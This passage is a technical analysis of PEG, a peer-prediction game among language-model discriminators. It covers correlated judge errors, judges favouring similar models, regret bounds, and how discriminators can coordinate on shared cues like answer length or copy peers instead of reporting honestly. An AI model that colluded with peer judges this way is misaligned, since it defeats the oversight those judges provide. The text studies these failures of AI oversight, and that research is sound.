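Using models from different companies reduces agreement on errors only slightly. On the HuggingFace data, Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. More accurate pairs also agreed more often on their errors, even after accounting for developer and architecture. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although the two models had no publicly stated relationship.

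Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, which is 0.68 in the running example. Independent discriminators therefore have a similarity of 0, and identical ones have a similarity of 1. The full version of the measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

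They also tested nine models as judges of 39 others. Each judge had to mark free-text answers correct or incorrect without an answer key, which is almost exactly the task of a PEG discriminator. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B). Goel and colleagues note that these results are correlations, and that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

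A larger panel does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models had an average error correlation of 0.39. Under the usual formula, k votes with average correlation φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, which gives 2.2 for the nine judges and 1.7 for three judges with the same correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. About half of the mistakes on these items came from overusing the label "contradiction", so the judges shared a bias towards that label as well as gaps in knowledge.

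PEG's models are closely related. Chen and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both the generator and one of the discriminators. A second discriminator, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is also based on Qwen and has the same developer as the third, deepseek-llm-7b-chat. Qwen2.5-7B was one of Goel and colleagues' nine judges, and the correlation between its scores and its similarity to the models it judged was 0.60 after controlling for accuracy.

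Including the generator's own model on the panel creates a further dependence. If Qwen gives a wrong answer because it judges that answer correct, the Qwen discriminator will probably accept it too. The overlap is incomplete because a model may reject an answer it has just given, as Jacob and colleagues observed. But the wrong answers the panel evaluates are the ones Qwen found plausible.

The sample outputs again fit this pattern, though eight questions are too few to establish much. Before any updates, the three discriminators were wrong on three, four and three of the eight questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect all three to be wrong on about half a question on average, but they were all wrong on two.

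### Shared cues

So far, the discriminators have reported their signals, even if the signals were poor. They may also be able to coordinate on something unrelated to their judgment.

Suppose half of the answers contain more than ten words, and length is unrelated to correctness. If every discriminator reports "correct" for long answers and "incorrect" for short ones, each pair's reports always match and use both labels equally often. The determinant is 0.25, so with four questions each discriminator earns 0.25 from each peer, compared with 0.0324 for honest discriminators in the running example. The majority vote's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 50%.

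A discriminator would not gain by becoming honest on its own either. Its honest signal is unrelated to the length of the answer, so its expected payment from peers that follow length is zero. With a mix of peers, honesty would earn a higher expected payment only if there were at least eight honest peers for each one that followed length.

Making the discriminators more accurate does not remove their incentive to follow the cue. Perfect discriminators earn 0.25 when half the answers are correct, the same as following the cue would earn, and only 0.0324 when 90% of the answers are correct.

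Kong's theorem excludes this case by definition. Each discriminator has one signal per question, and its strategy may use only that signal and its own private randomness. Length is a second piece of information that every discriminator has, so it acts as shared randomness. A language model receives the whole text of the question and the answer, and its report can depend on parts of the text that have no bearing on correctness. Goel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that model judges favour longer texts and options in certain positions. PEG's discriminators have access to such cues, though this evidence does not show that they rely on them.

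Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved a general version of this point for people in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. A student who reads an essay carefully gets a useful signal of its quality, but a quick glance reveals its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes. Their result covers any payment, including the determinant payment, that uses only the agents' reports and does not require knowing how the signals are distributed.

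The proof starts with two kinds of signal that a payment can elicit, meaning that reporting either one is an equilibrium. If one earns more, suppose it is the useless cue and the other is the careful judgment. Everyone then does at least as well by reporting the cue, and someone does better. The payment cannot prevent this because it depends only on the reports, which don't show which signal they came from. If both signals earn the same, honest reporting at best ties with reporting the cue.

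The result is stronger if careful judgment takes effort. If the two signals have the same distribution but only the careful one requires effort, every agent prefers the equilibrium in which all of them report the cue. This second result applies less to PEG, whose discriminators are supposed to judge without effort. The answer-length example holds even if careful judgment takes no effort.

Gao and colleagues' solution is to check some reports against trusted ones, such as grades from a teaching assistant. In their simplest scheme, an agent earns a reward for matching the trusted report if the agent's report is checked, and a flat fee if it is not. Honesty is then a dominant strategy if checks are likely enough to make careful judgment worth the effort. If judgment takes no effort, any chance of a check above zero is enough.

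Surprisingly, they also show that replacing the flat fee with peer prediction can increase the number of checks needed. In the schemes they examined, making the honest equilibrium the best one for everyone takes at least as many checks as making honesty dominant under the flat fee. An agent whose peers all follow a cue would lose its peer payment by becoming honest, so the checks have to make up for that loss.

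The same applies to the determinant payment. In the four-question example, a discriminator with two peers that follow length loses 0.5 by becoming honest. If labelling a known answer correctly earns 1, becoming honest gains it 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per known answer. To offset the loss, the designer would need about 1.7 known answers for every batch of four, or a larger reward. A small bonus for known answers breaks the tie between honest and flipped reports, but it does not stop discriminators from coordinating on a cue.

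Another reply is to keep peer prediction but reward agents only for information beyond the cue. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, assume that agents who know more can predict the opinions of agents who know less. For example, a student who has graded an essay carefully can guess what grade a careless student would give. Agents report their own opinions and may also report the less informed opinions. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) describes the result as a hierarchy of signals ranked by the effort needed to obtain them, in which agents are rewarded for the information that the higher-effort signals add.

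This would be harder to apply to PEG. A model can read an answer's length and judge its correctness in the same pass, so neither task clearly takes more effort. A hierarchy of expertise, in which a strong model predicts a weak model's verdicts, is more plausible, but the strong model would need information about which cues affect those verdicts.

There is a simpler remedy, but it works only for cues the designer has thought of, such as length. The payment allows any division of the batch into two groups, so the designer can put the long answers in one group and the short answers in the other. A discriminator that follows length then gives every answer in a group the same label, so its determinants are zero. Honest discriminators still earn 0.0324 because length is unrelated to correctness.

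### One strategy for every question

The remaining assumption is that a discriminator converts signals into reports in the same way for every question. Kong cites a result by Shnayder and colleagues that this assumption is unnecessary for payments linear in the joint probabilities of the reports, but the determinant payment is not linear. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that the discriminators have "no task-specific information to adapt to". But a discriminator's prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, and its policy has separate probabilities for each question.

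We can calculate what the payment rewards in that case directly from its formula, though neither Kong nor Chen and colleagues give this calculation. We take one question in the first group and one peer, and hold all the other reports fixed. Let n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀ count the other questions in the group by the pair of reports they received, with the discriminator's own report first and the peer's second.

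If the peer reports 1 on the chosen question, then reporting 1 adds one to n₁₁ and reporting 0 adds one to n₀₁. The difference between the two determinants is:

[(n₁₁ + 1)n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁] − [n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀(n₀₁ + 1)] = n₀₀ + n₁₀

This is the number of other questions in the group that the peer marked 0. If the peer reports 0 on the chosen question, the difference is instead:

[n₁₁n₀₀ − (n₁₀ + 1)n₀₁] − [n₁₁(n₀₀ + 1) − n₁₀n₀₁] = −(n₁₁ + n₀₁)

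This difference is minus the number of other questions that the peer marked 1. The payment multiplies each difference by det(M₂), the determinant of the other group's matrix.

| Peer's report on this question | Gain from reporting 1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | det(M₂) × number of the group's other questions that the peer marked 0 |
| 0 | −det(M₂) × number of the group's other questions that the peer marked 1 |

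When det(M₂) is positive, the discriminator never loses by copying the peer, regardless of its own signal, and it gains if the peer gave any other question in the group the opposite label. When det(M₂) is negative, its best choice is to contradict the peer, again regardless of its own signal.

The formula agrees with the worked batch of eight questions. On question 6, A and C both reported "incorrect". A had marked one other question in the group "correct", and C had marked two. The other group's determinants were 4 for the pair A and B and 2 for the pair B and C, so B's gain from reporting "correct" was −4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −8, which is the difference between the payments of 8 and 16 found earlier.

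In practice, the peer's policy is a probability. Write p for the probability that the peer reports "correct" on the chosen question, p̄ for its average probability on the group's other questions, and m for the number of questions in the group. The expected gain from reporting "correct" is then:

E[det(M₂)] × (m − 1) × (p − p̄)

If the expected determinant is positive, a discriminator therefore gains by reporting "correct" whenever its peer is more likely than usual to do the same.

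This is compatible with Kong's theorem. An agent in Kong's setting does not know what its peer thinks of a particular question, so its own signal is the best evidence it has. In the running example, a "correct" signal raises the probability that an honest peer reports "correct" from 50% to 68%, so the agent's best attempt at copying its peer is to report honestly. PEG's updates repeat the same questions with the same peers, so a discriminator learns from its payments which way each peer leans on each question. This is much better evidence than the signal, which affects only the policy that the discriminator starts with.

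Suppose a discriminator is 90% sure that an answer is wrong, while both of its peers give "correct" a probability of 0.9 on this question and average 0.5 on the others. With two groups of four questions and an expected determinant of 12 × 0.09 = 1.08 for each peer, the gain from reporting "correct" is 2 × 1.08 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.59. If the peers' policies stay fixed, ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1 multiply the discriminator's odds of reporting "correct" by exp(2.59) = 13.4, which raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.60. If the discriminator was right at first, the updates have turned its correct judgment into an error.

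With separate policies, the game also has many more equilibria. Suppose all the discriminators agree on a list of eight labels that includes at least one "correct" and one "incorrect" in each group of four. Both determinants are then positive, and no discriminator can gain by changing any of its reports. Each group has 14 such lists, so 14 × 14 = 196 of the 256 possible lists of labels are equilibria of this kind, and at most one of them matches the truth. If each group has two answers labelled "correct" and two labelled "incorrect", each discriminator earns 16 from each peer, while honest discriminators with perfect signals would average 9. Frongillo's alternating pattern of labels was an example with four questions, but discriminators can arrive at such a pattern by copying each other, without planning it in advance.

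PEG could satisfy the assumption if it treated each discriminator's initial judgment as its signal and updated only the 2 × 2 table that converts signals into reports. The update could then change how honest a discriminator was, but not its report on a single question alone. An honest discriminator would repeat its initial judgments, so the majority vote would be the same as before the game. Any improvement on that vote must come from changing the labels of individual questions, which the honesty theorem does not cover.

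## How regret grows when agents keep several policies

The honesty theorem does not cover separate policies for each question, but Chen and colleagues' regret theorem does. It bounds an agent's regret over T updates, and the bound grows by a factor of √K when the agent keeps K policies. Whether that factor is right depends on how the agent uses the K policies, which is easiest to see from the bound for a single policy.

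### The bound for one policy

Let π_t be an agent's policy in round t, f_t its utility in that round, and g_t the gradient of f_t at π_t, with one entry for each label. We write g · π for the sum of the entries of g, each multiplied by the probability π gives its label.

Mirror descent sets the new policy to the π that maximises η g_t · π − KL(π‖π_t), a compromise between raising the utility and staying close to the old policy. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) explains that measuring closeness by KL divergence leads to the multiplicative update that PEG uses.

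The bound compares the agent with a fixed policy π*, called the comparator. It depends on M, the largest absolute value of any entry of any gradient, and on D = KL(π*‖π₁), the divergence between the comparator and the starting policy. The proof tracks how the divergence between the comparator and the agent's current policy changes from round to round.

1. If the utility is concave, its graph lies below its tangent. The loss in one round therefore satisfies f_t(π*) − f_t(π_t) ≤ g_t · (π* − π_t).
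2. The update sets log(π_{t+1}/π_t) = η g_t − log Z_t for each label, where Z_t is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Averaging both sides over π* gives KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) = η g_t · π* − log Z_t.
3. Since every gradient entry lies between −M and M, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) gives log Z_t ≤ η g_t · π_t + η²M²/2.
4. Combining the last two steps and dividing by η gives g_t · (π* − π_t) ≤ [KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1})]/η + ηM²/2.
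5. Adding up all T rounds cancels every divergence except the first and the last. The last is never negative, so we can drop it, which leaves

Regret ≤ D/η + ηM²T/2

Whenever the agent loses to the comparator by more than ηM²/2, its policy moves closer to the comparator. This can happen only so often, because the divergence starts at D and cannot fall below zero.

For example, suppose a policy gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5, and the reward is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The comparator, which always reports "correct", gets 0.5 more reward than the policy in this round. At η = 0.1, the update raises the probability of "correct" to 0.525, and the divergence falls from 0.693 to 0.644. The right-hand side of step 4 is 0.049/0.1 + 0.05 = 0.54, slightly more than the 0.5 difference in reward.

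A small step size makes D/η large because the agent learns slowly. A large one makes ηM²T/2 large because the agent overreacts to each round. The two terms are equal at η = √(2D/(M²T)), and the bound is then

Regret ≤ M√(2DT)

*Potential-Function Proofs for First-Order Methods* (2017) gives the same two-term bound. Farina (2024), in *Online mirror descent*, derives it with inequalities that also cover other measures of distance between policies. Chen and colleagues' proof follows the same steps as Farina's.

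If M = 1, two labels start out equally likely, and the comparator always chooses the same one, then D = ln 2. The regret over 10,000 rounds is then at most √(2 × 0.693 × 10,000), or about 118, which is 0.012 per round.

D is larger if the agent starts out confident of the wrong label. A policy that gives the comparator's label a probability of 0.001 has D = ln 1,000 = 6.9, and its regret bound over 10,000 rounds is 372. If that label pays 1, the other pays 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the policy needs 70 updates before it gives the better label the higher probability. If the label's probability starts at zero, it stays there, because each update multiplies the current probability.

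### When the number of rounds is unknown

The best step size depends on the number of rounds, T. If the agent doesn't know T in advance, it can use the doubling trick, which divides the rounds into phases of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At the start of each phase, the agent resets the step size to the best value for that phase's length.

The bound for a phase of length 2^i is M√(2D × 2^i). If the last phase is number I, adding up the phases gives

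M√(2D) × (1 + √2 + … + (√2)^I) ≤ M√(2DT) × √2/(√2 − 1)

because 2^I is at most T. The doubling trick therefore costs a factor of at most √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.41. One remark in Farina's notes gives the resulting growth as √(log T), but the proof below it gives √T.

The calculation uses the same D for every phase, so the agent must also return to its initial policy at the start of each one. If it changed only the step size, it could start a phase with a policy further from the comparator than the initial one.

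Another option is to reduce the step size a little in every round. Farina notes that this works but needs a more careful proof, since the divergences in step 5 no longer cancel when each is divided by a different η. *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) handles this with a stabilised version of mirror descent. For an agent that starts with n equally likely choices, the paper's bound again has two parts, with ln n divided by the final step size in place of D/η.

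The doubling bound gives no information for short runs. At T = 10, M = 1 and D = ln 2, it is 3.41 × 3.72 = 12.7, but if utilities lie between 0 and 1, regret over ten rounds cannot exceed 10. The bound is below the maximum possible regret only for runs of 17 rounds or more, and it takes about 1,600 rounds to guarantee an average regret below 0.1. PEG's experiments fixed the number of updates at ten in advance, so they did not need doubling, and the bound without it is 3.72.

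### A step size that depends on the answer

The best step size also depends on D, the divergence from the starting policy to the best policy in hindsight. D is harder to know than T because it depends on the best policy, which learning is meant to find.

A wrong guess for D usually raises the regret bound only a little. If the agent uses D₀ in place of D, the bound becomes M√(T/2) × (D/√D₀ + √D₀). A guess that is four times too high or too low raises the bound by 25%, and one that is 100 times off multiplies it by about five, but the bound still grows as √T. An agent that starts with n equally likely choices can also use D₀ = ln n, because no comparator is further away than that.

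*Online Learning* presents this as a general dilemma, since the best step size for one comparator may be poor for another. The book addresses it with "parameter-free" algorithms based on a coin-betting game, which have nearly optimal regret bounds against all comparators at once. A lower bound on the gambler's final wealth in that game gives an upper bound on the learner's regret.

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 sets the step size using the unknown D. Its formula also appears to contain a misprint. For a run with 2^i ≤ T < 2^(i+1), it divides by the exponent i, whereas the appendix proof divides by 2^i. At T = 10,000, the divisor would be 13 instead of 8,192, and the step size would be 25 times too large. The bound would then grow almost in proportion to T.

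With the experiments' fixed step size of 0.1, M = 1 and D = ln 2, the two-term bound is 6.9 + 0.05T, which is 7.4 after ten rounds and 507 after 10,000. A fixed step size is reasonable for a short run, but the regret bound it gives grows linearly with T.

### PEG's theorem and the factor of √K

For an agent with K policies, Theorem 2 states that

Regret ≤ √2/(√2 − 1) × M√(2KDT)

This is the single-policy bound, including the cost of doubling, multiplied by √K. The factor comes from Lemma 17, by which an agent that updates K policies independently, each with regret of order √T, has total regret of order √(KT). Chen and colleagues give no proof, but describe the lemma as a classical result in online learning and bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes only that action's payoff.

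Classical results of order √(KT) apply to other situations. The table gives the regret bounds for several ways of using K policies, with M = 1, D = ln 2 for each policy, K = 8, T = 10,000 and no doubling.

| How the agent uses its policies | Growth of regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Updates one policy | √T | 118 |
| Chooses among K fixed policies and observes every payoff | √(T log K) | 204 |
| Chooses among K fixed policies and observes only the chosen one's payoff | √(KT) | About 2,300 |
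| Updates K policies, using one per round | √(KT) | 333 |
| Updates K policies in every round and adds up their utilities | K√T | 942 |
| Updates K policies in every round and averages their utilities | √T | 118 |

PEG updates every policy in every round. Lemma 17 would give it a bound of 333, but the bound is 942 when the agent's utility is the sum over questions.

### Choosing one policy from several

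Suppose an agent has K fixed policies and must choose one in each round. If it can observe what each would have earned, it can treat the policies as labels and run mirror descent on the probabilities of choosing them. It starts with equal probabilities, so D is at most ln K and the regret is at most M√(2T ln K). This bound is 204 with eight policies and only 296 with 80.

In *On-line Adaptative Curriculum Learning for GANs*, Doan, Monteiro and colleagues (2018) use this approach to decide how much a generator should learn from each of several discriminators. They argue that a powerful discriminator may give the generator no useful gradient towards kinds of sample it has stopped producing. A weaker discriminator distinguishes less sharply between kinds of sample, so its gradient can lead the generator back to the missing ones. The generator still needs the powerful discriminator to produce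 high-quality samples.

After each update, the method measures how much the generator's samples have improved according to each discriminator. It can measure this even for discriminators with little weight, so feedback is complete. Each discriminator's weight is then proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is a moving average of these improvements. With a different reward and no averaging, the rule reduces to the exponential weighting that Durugkar and colleagues used in GMAN.

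Doan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 25 clusters. With three discriminators, it covered all 25, compared with 20 for equal weights and 17 for a standard GAN. The share of high-quality samples was 92.9%, about the same as with equal weights (93.4%) and higher than for the standard GAN (88%). In another test, the generator initially produced only two of eight clusters. The method recovered all six missing clusters, while a standard GAN recovered two.

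The √(T log K) bound does not apply to this version of the rule, however, because the bound requires weights that depend on total past rewards instead of a moving average. Suppose one of two discriminators always has a reward of 1 and the other always has 0. At λ = 1, the moving-average rule eventually settles at a weight of 0.73 for the better one. It then loses 0.27 in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. But a moving average can adapt faster when the best discriminator changes during training, which is what Doan and colleagues want, and regret against a single fixed choice does not measure this well.

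If the agent observes only the payoff of the policy it chose, it has to spend rounds trying the others. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) uses a bandit algorithm called Exp3 to choose which of several tasks to train a network on next, since training on one task doesn't reveal how much the network would have learned from another. Exp3 also updates its weights multiplicatively.

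*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains why regret of about √(KT) is unavoidable. With K = 8 policies and T = 10,000 rounds, the agent must use at least one policy no more than 1,250 times. After that many tries, it can't reliably tell a policy that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 52.8% of the time. If it overlooks the better policy, it loses about 0.028 × 10,000 = 280 successes, close to √(KT) ≈ 283.

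The constants are much less certain than the growth rate. The lower bound in that work is √(KT)/20, or 14 in this example, while the upper bound for a version of Exp3 is about 2,300. A later algorithm removes the extra logarithm from the upper bound, so the regret of the best algorithm grows as √(KT).

In both of these problems, a learner makes one decision per round and its regret is measured against the best of the K policies, while PEG's agents make K decisions per round and their regret is measured against the best combination of K separate choices.

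### Updating several policies

Suppose instead that an agent has one policy for each of K questions, but only one question comes up in each round. If question k comes up T_k times, its policy has regret of at most M√(2DT_k). The numbers T_k add up to T, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the total to

M√(2D) × (√T₁ + … + √T_K) ≤ M√(2DKT)

With eight questions that each come up 1,250 times, each policy's bound is 41.6 and the total is 333. Lemma 17 is correct in this case.

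In PEG, all eight questions come up in every round, so each policy goes through the full 10,000 updates. Each policy has a bound of about 118, and the eight bounds sum to 942. The difference arises because T in the formula above counts updates across all policies. Eight policies with 10,000 updates each make 80,000 updates, and setting T = 80,000 also gives 942.

Chen and colleagues define the generator's regret as a sum over questions, so the larger figure applies to it. The factor of √K could still be correct if D in Theorem 2 is the total divergence over all questions, which their notation allows. Adding the two-term bounds of K policies with the same step size gives D_total/η + KηM²T/2, which equals M√(2K D_total T) at the best step size.

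With D = ln 2 for each of eight questions, D_total is 5.5 and the bound is again 942. Adding more questions of the same kind increases both K and D_total, so the bound grows in proportion to K. It grows only as √K if D_total stays fixed, for example because the starting policies are already right on all the added questions.

No learning rule can avoid the factor of K in general. Suppose a coin toss decides in each round which of two labels scores 1 and which scores 0. Any learner then scores T/2 on average. In hindsight, always choosing the label that came up more often would have scored about 0.4√T more on average, or about 40 more over 10,000 rounds. With 16 questions and independent coin tosses, the expected regret is 16 times that, or about 638. If D were the divergence for one question, the bound would be only 471 with a factor of √16.

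If the agent's utility is the average over the questions instead of the sum, the bound returns to 118, because dividing the utility by K divides the regret by K. Averaging also divides each gradient by K, so the agent needs a step size K times larger to learn at the same speed.

### Are the gradients bounded?

Theorem 2 requires a limit on the gradients. Chen and colleagues limit the square root of the sum of squared entries. The proof needs only a limit on the largest entry, which can't exceed that square root, so their assumption is sufficient.

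The generator's gradient for each answer is the probability that the majority label will match the target. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so M = 1 is enough.

A discriminator's gradients are bounded, but the bound depends strongly on the number of questions. Adding the same amount to both entries of a two-label gradient doesn't change the update, so M can be half the difference between the two entries. This difference is what the discriminator gains by changing one report. By the formula in the previous section, the gain from one peer is at most the determinant of the other group multiplied by the number of other questions in the changed report's group.

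With two groups of four questions, a determinant is at most 2 × 2 = 4 and the gain is at most 4 × 3 = 12. With two groups of eight, the gain is at most 16 × 7 = 112. Doubling the batch therefore multiplies the gradient bound by more than nine. This growth is not visible in Theorem 2 because M is treated as a constant there.

The largest possible payment from one peer grows even faster, from 4² = 16 with eight questions to 16² = 256 with sixteen. If we divide the payments by these maximums, the total bound for all questions is 3√(2DT) with eight questions and 3.5√(2DT) with sixteen, and it stays below 4√(2DT) however large the batch. On this scale, adding questions hardly raises a discriminator's regret bound, because each question affects a smaller share of the payment. But like Theorem 2, this calculation requires the utility to be concave.

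The gradients that PEG computes in practice can be much larger, because the algorithm estimates them from sampled reports, whereas Theorem 2 assumes exact gradients. If the policy consists of the label probabilities, the estimate for a reported label is the payment divided by that label's probability. This estimate is correct on average, but a payment of 8 for a label with probability 0.01 gives an estimate of 800. At a learning rate of 0.1, one such estimate would multiply the label's odds by e⁸⁰.

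Averaging many samples makes such jumps smaller. PEG could also avoid sampling the discriminator's own report. The designer knows the payment rule and has all the peers' reports, so they could calculate exactly what each label would have earned against them, as in the worked batch earlier.

### Is the utility concave?

The first step of the proof requires concavity. For given discriminators, the generator's expected reward on a question is a sum of probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is linear and therefore concave.

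Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators' utility is concave near the truthful policy. They argue that this policy maximises the utility and that the updates stay close to it. But a maximum does not imply concavity when it lies at the edge of the allowed range. For example, x² is largest at x = 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, but it is convex everywhere.

The determinant payment has exactly this form. For a discriminator with one reporting strategy, the expected payment found earlier is

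f = Cd², with d = 1 − a − b

where C is what honesty would earn against the same peers, and a and b are the probabilities of misreporting "correct" and "incorrect" signals. This is convex in a and b, so the assumption fails however close the strategy is to honesty, unless C is zero.

A bound of order √T survives nevertheless. Chen and colleagues do not give the following calculation, but it needs only a change to the first step of the proof. In one round, the discriminator earns C(1 − d²) less than it would by being honest. The proof replaces this loss with the slope multiplied by the distance to honesty, which is 2Cd(1 − d). As long as d is positive, the ratio of the true loss to its replacement is

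(1 − d²) / (2d(1 − d)) = (1 + d)/(2d)

| a + b | d | True loss | Loss used in the proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19C | 0.18C | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64C | 0.48C | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75C | 0.50C | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99C | 0.18C | 5.50 |

The remaining steps of the proof don't use concavity, so they still bound the sum of the replacement losses. If a + b never exceeds ½, the true regret is at most 1.5 times that bound. The strategy has one row of probabilities for each of the two signals, so the bound is the sum of two single-policy bounds. The ratio does not depend on C, so C may change from round to round as the peers learn.

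With exact gradients, if a discriminator starts with a + b at or below ½, the slope is always either zero or in the direction of truthful reporting, so a and b never rise.

The actual regret can be far below the bound. Suppose a discriminator in the running example judges eight questions, has two honest peers, and starts by misreporting each signal 20% of the time. It would earn 2.33 per round by reporting honestly. At a learning rate of 0.1, its regret is about 6.0 after ten updates and never exceeds 6.2. Regret stays this low because every update moves the discriminator towards honesty, whereas the √T bound also covers payoffs that keep changing direction.

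As a + b approaches 1, the ratio in the table grows without limit, and the guarantee disappears. If a discriminator starts at a + b = 1, its reports don't depend on its signal, and its slope is zero. With exact gradients, it would never change its strategy, so it would lose C in every round and its regret would grow in proportion to T.

PEG's separate policies for each question make the payment non-concave in another way. If the peer's policy is fixed, the expected payment is the product of two expected determinants, one for each group. The discriminator can change each determinant separately by adjusting its policies in that group. If both determinants are 2, the payment is 4, and if both are 4, it is 16. Halfway between these policies, both determinants are 3 and the payment is 9. A concave function would be at least 10 there, the average of 4 and 16.

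A discriminator that gives every question the same probability of "correct", such as 0.7, has expected determinants of zero in both groups. Its gradients are also zero, so with exact gradients it never learns. If its two peers have settled on the same labels, with two "correct" and two "incorrect" in each group, it would earn 32 per round by copying them. It earns nothing instead, so its regret after 10,000 rounds is 320,000.

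The factor of 1.5 also applies to separate policies if there is one peer, its policies do not change, and both determinants stay at or above half of their highest possible values. The argument does not extend to peers that are also learning, because the discriminator's determinants can then be higher than the comparator's in some rounds and lower in others, and the ratio of true loss to replacement loss no longer has a fixed limit.

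## Whether low regret leads to truthful play

An agent with low regret has earned almost as much as its best fixed strategy would have against the same peers. If the peers' reports carry no information, every strategy earns about the same, so an agent can have low regret without ever being honest. Feng and colleagues prove that no payments in a very broad class can prevent this.

### No regret without honesty

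In their setting, two agents, Alice and Bob, judge one new question per round. The payment can depend only on their last k reports, for some fixed k. One such payment rule is correlated agreement, a sequential version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. Alice earns 1 if her report matches Bob's report on the same question, and loses 1 if it matches his report on the previous question.

Suppose both agents ignore the questions and toss coins. Each has an expected payment of zero. Honest reporting would also have earned Alice zero on average, because her signals are unrelated to Bob's coin tosses. In hindsight, some fixed strategy will have done better by luck, but its total payment over 10,000 rounds will be only about 56 higher. Alice's regret is therefore about 0.006 per round, and it approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

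Feng and colleagues' theorem covers every payment with a fixed memory, even one whose formula changes over time. For any such payment, there are no-regret algorithms under which the agents never settle on honesty. The proof constructs them as follows:

1. Divide the rounds into blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. At the start of a block, each agent generates fake signals. They have the same frequencies as its real signals but are unrelated to the questions.
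3. Each agent picks one of the four pure strategies (truthful, flipped, always 1, always 0), favouring those that would have earned more in earlier blocks. It applies this strategy to its fake signals and commits to the resulting reports for the whole block.

Bob's reports don't depend on the questions, so Alice earns no more by using her real signals than her fake ones. With exponential weights, she earns about as much as the best of the four strategies would have earned with fake signals, and therefore with real ones. The blocks get longer so that payments spanning two blocks become a negligible share of the total. Regret then grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4). Fixing the outcome of every random choice turns the algorithms into a pre-agreed sequence of reports that has low regret and ignores the signals.

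Low regret implies more if a discriminator always has an informative peer. Under the determinant payment, a discriminator that uses one strategy throughout each batch earns C(1 − d²) less per round than it would by being honest. As before, C is what honesty would earn against the same peers, and d = 1 − a − b, where a and b are the probabilities of misreporting the two signals. If C never falls below some positive level, the average of 1 − d² is at most the average regret divided by that level. With eight questions and two honest peers, C = 2.33, so an average regret of 0.1 means that 1 − d² averages at most 0.043. The discriminator must be almost completely honest or almost completely flipped in most rounds, but we can't tell which from its regret.

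Feng and colleagues also prove a near-converse: agents who settle on honesty have no regret. The result requires that the honest equilibrium give higher payoffs than any other equilibrium except a relabelling of it, and that both agents flipping their reports also be an equilibrium. Once Bob is permanently honest, honesty is Alice's best fixed strategy. If she is also honest from then on, the effect of her early mistakes on her average payoff becomes negligible over time.

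### Learners that do settle on honesty

A guarantee of honesty therefore needs a condition on how the agents learn. Feng and colleagues consider agents that choose among the four pure strategies based only on the total each strategy would have earned so far. The rule for choosing must be the same in every round, give strategies with equal totals equal probability, and never make a strategy with a higher total less likely than one with a lower total. As one strategy's lead grows, its probability must approach 1. Exponential weights with a fixed learning rate meets these conditions. So does always choosing the strategy with the highest total, although that is not a no-regret rule in general.

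Their main theorem is that under correlated agreement, two such agents will, with probability one, eventually either both report honestly in every round or both report the opposite label in every round. It assumes two labels, independent questions and positively correlated signals.

The proof is manageable because only one total per agent matters. Always reporting "correct" gains 1 when Bob's reports switch to "correct" and loses 1 when they switch back, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and flipping are negatives of each other. In the running example, if Bob is honest, Alice's total for honesty rises by 0.18 per round on average, reaching about 9 after 50 rounds. If she chooses each strategy with probability proportional to the exponential of its total, her chance of choosing anything but honesty is then less than 1 in 2,500. Her honesty also raises Bob's total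 for honesty. If Alice is honest while Bob flips, both lose 0.18 per round on average, so the lead of each agent's current strategy over the others shrinks until one of them switches.

The theorem published in 2022 was too strong, and a revised version of the paper adds the missing condition. As a strategy's lead grows, the probability of choosing another must fall fast enough to have a finite integral. Suppose it fell only as 1 divided by the lead, and the lead grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The expected number of departures would then be proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, so the agents would never stop trying other strategies. Exponential weights meets the condition. Without the condition, the probability of the shared strategy still tends to 1.

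Feng and colleagues count joint flipping as success because no one can tell it apart from joint honesty using the reports alone. They note that one extra bit of information, such as which signal is more common, would be enough to distinguish them. If 90% of answers are correct, honest agents with 80% accuracy report "correct" 74% of the time, and agents who flip their reports do so 26% of the time. In the running example both signals are equally common, so the designer would need some known answers. With more than two agents, the theorem applies to separate pairs, and one pair may settle on honesty while another settles on flipping.

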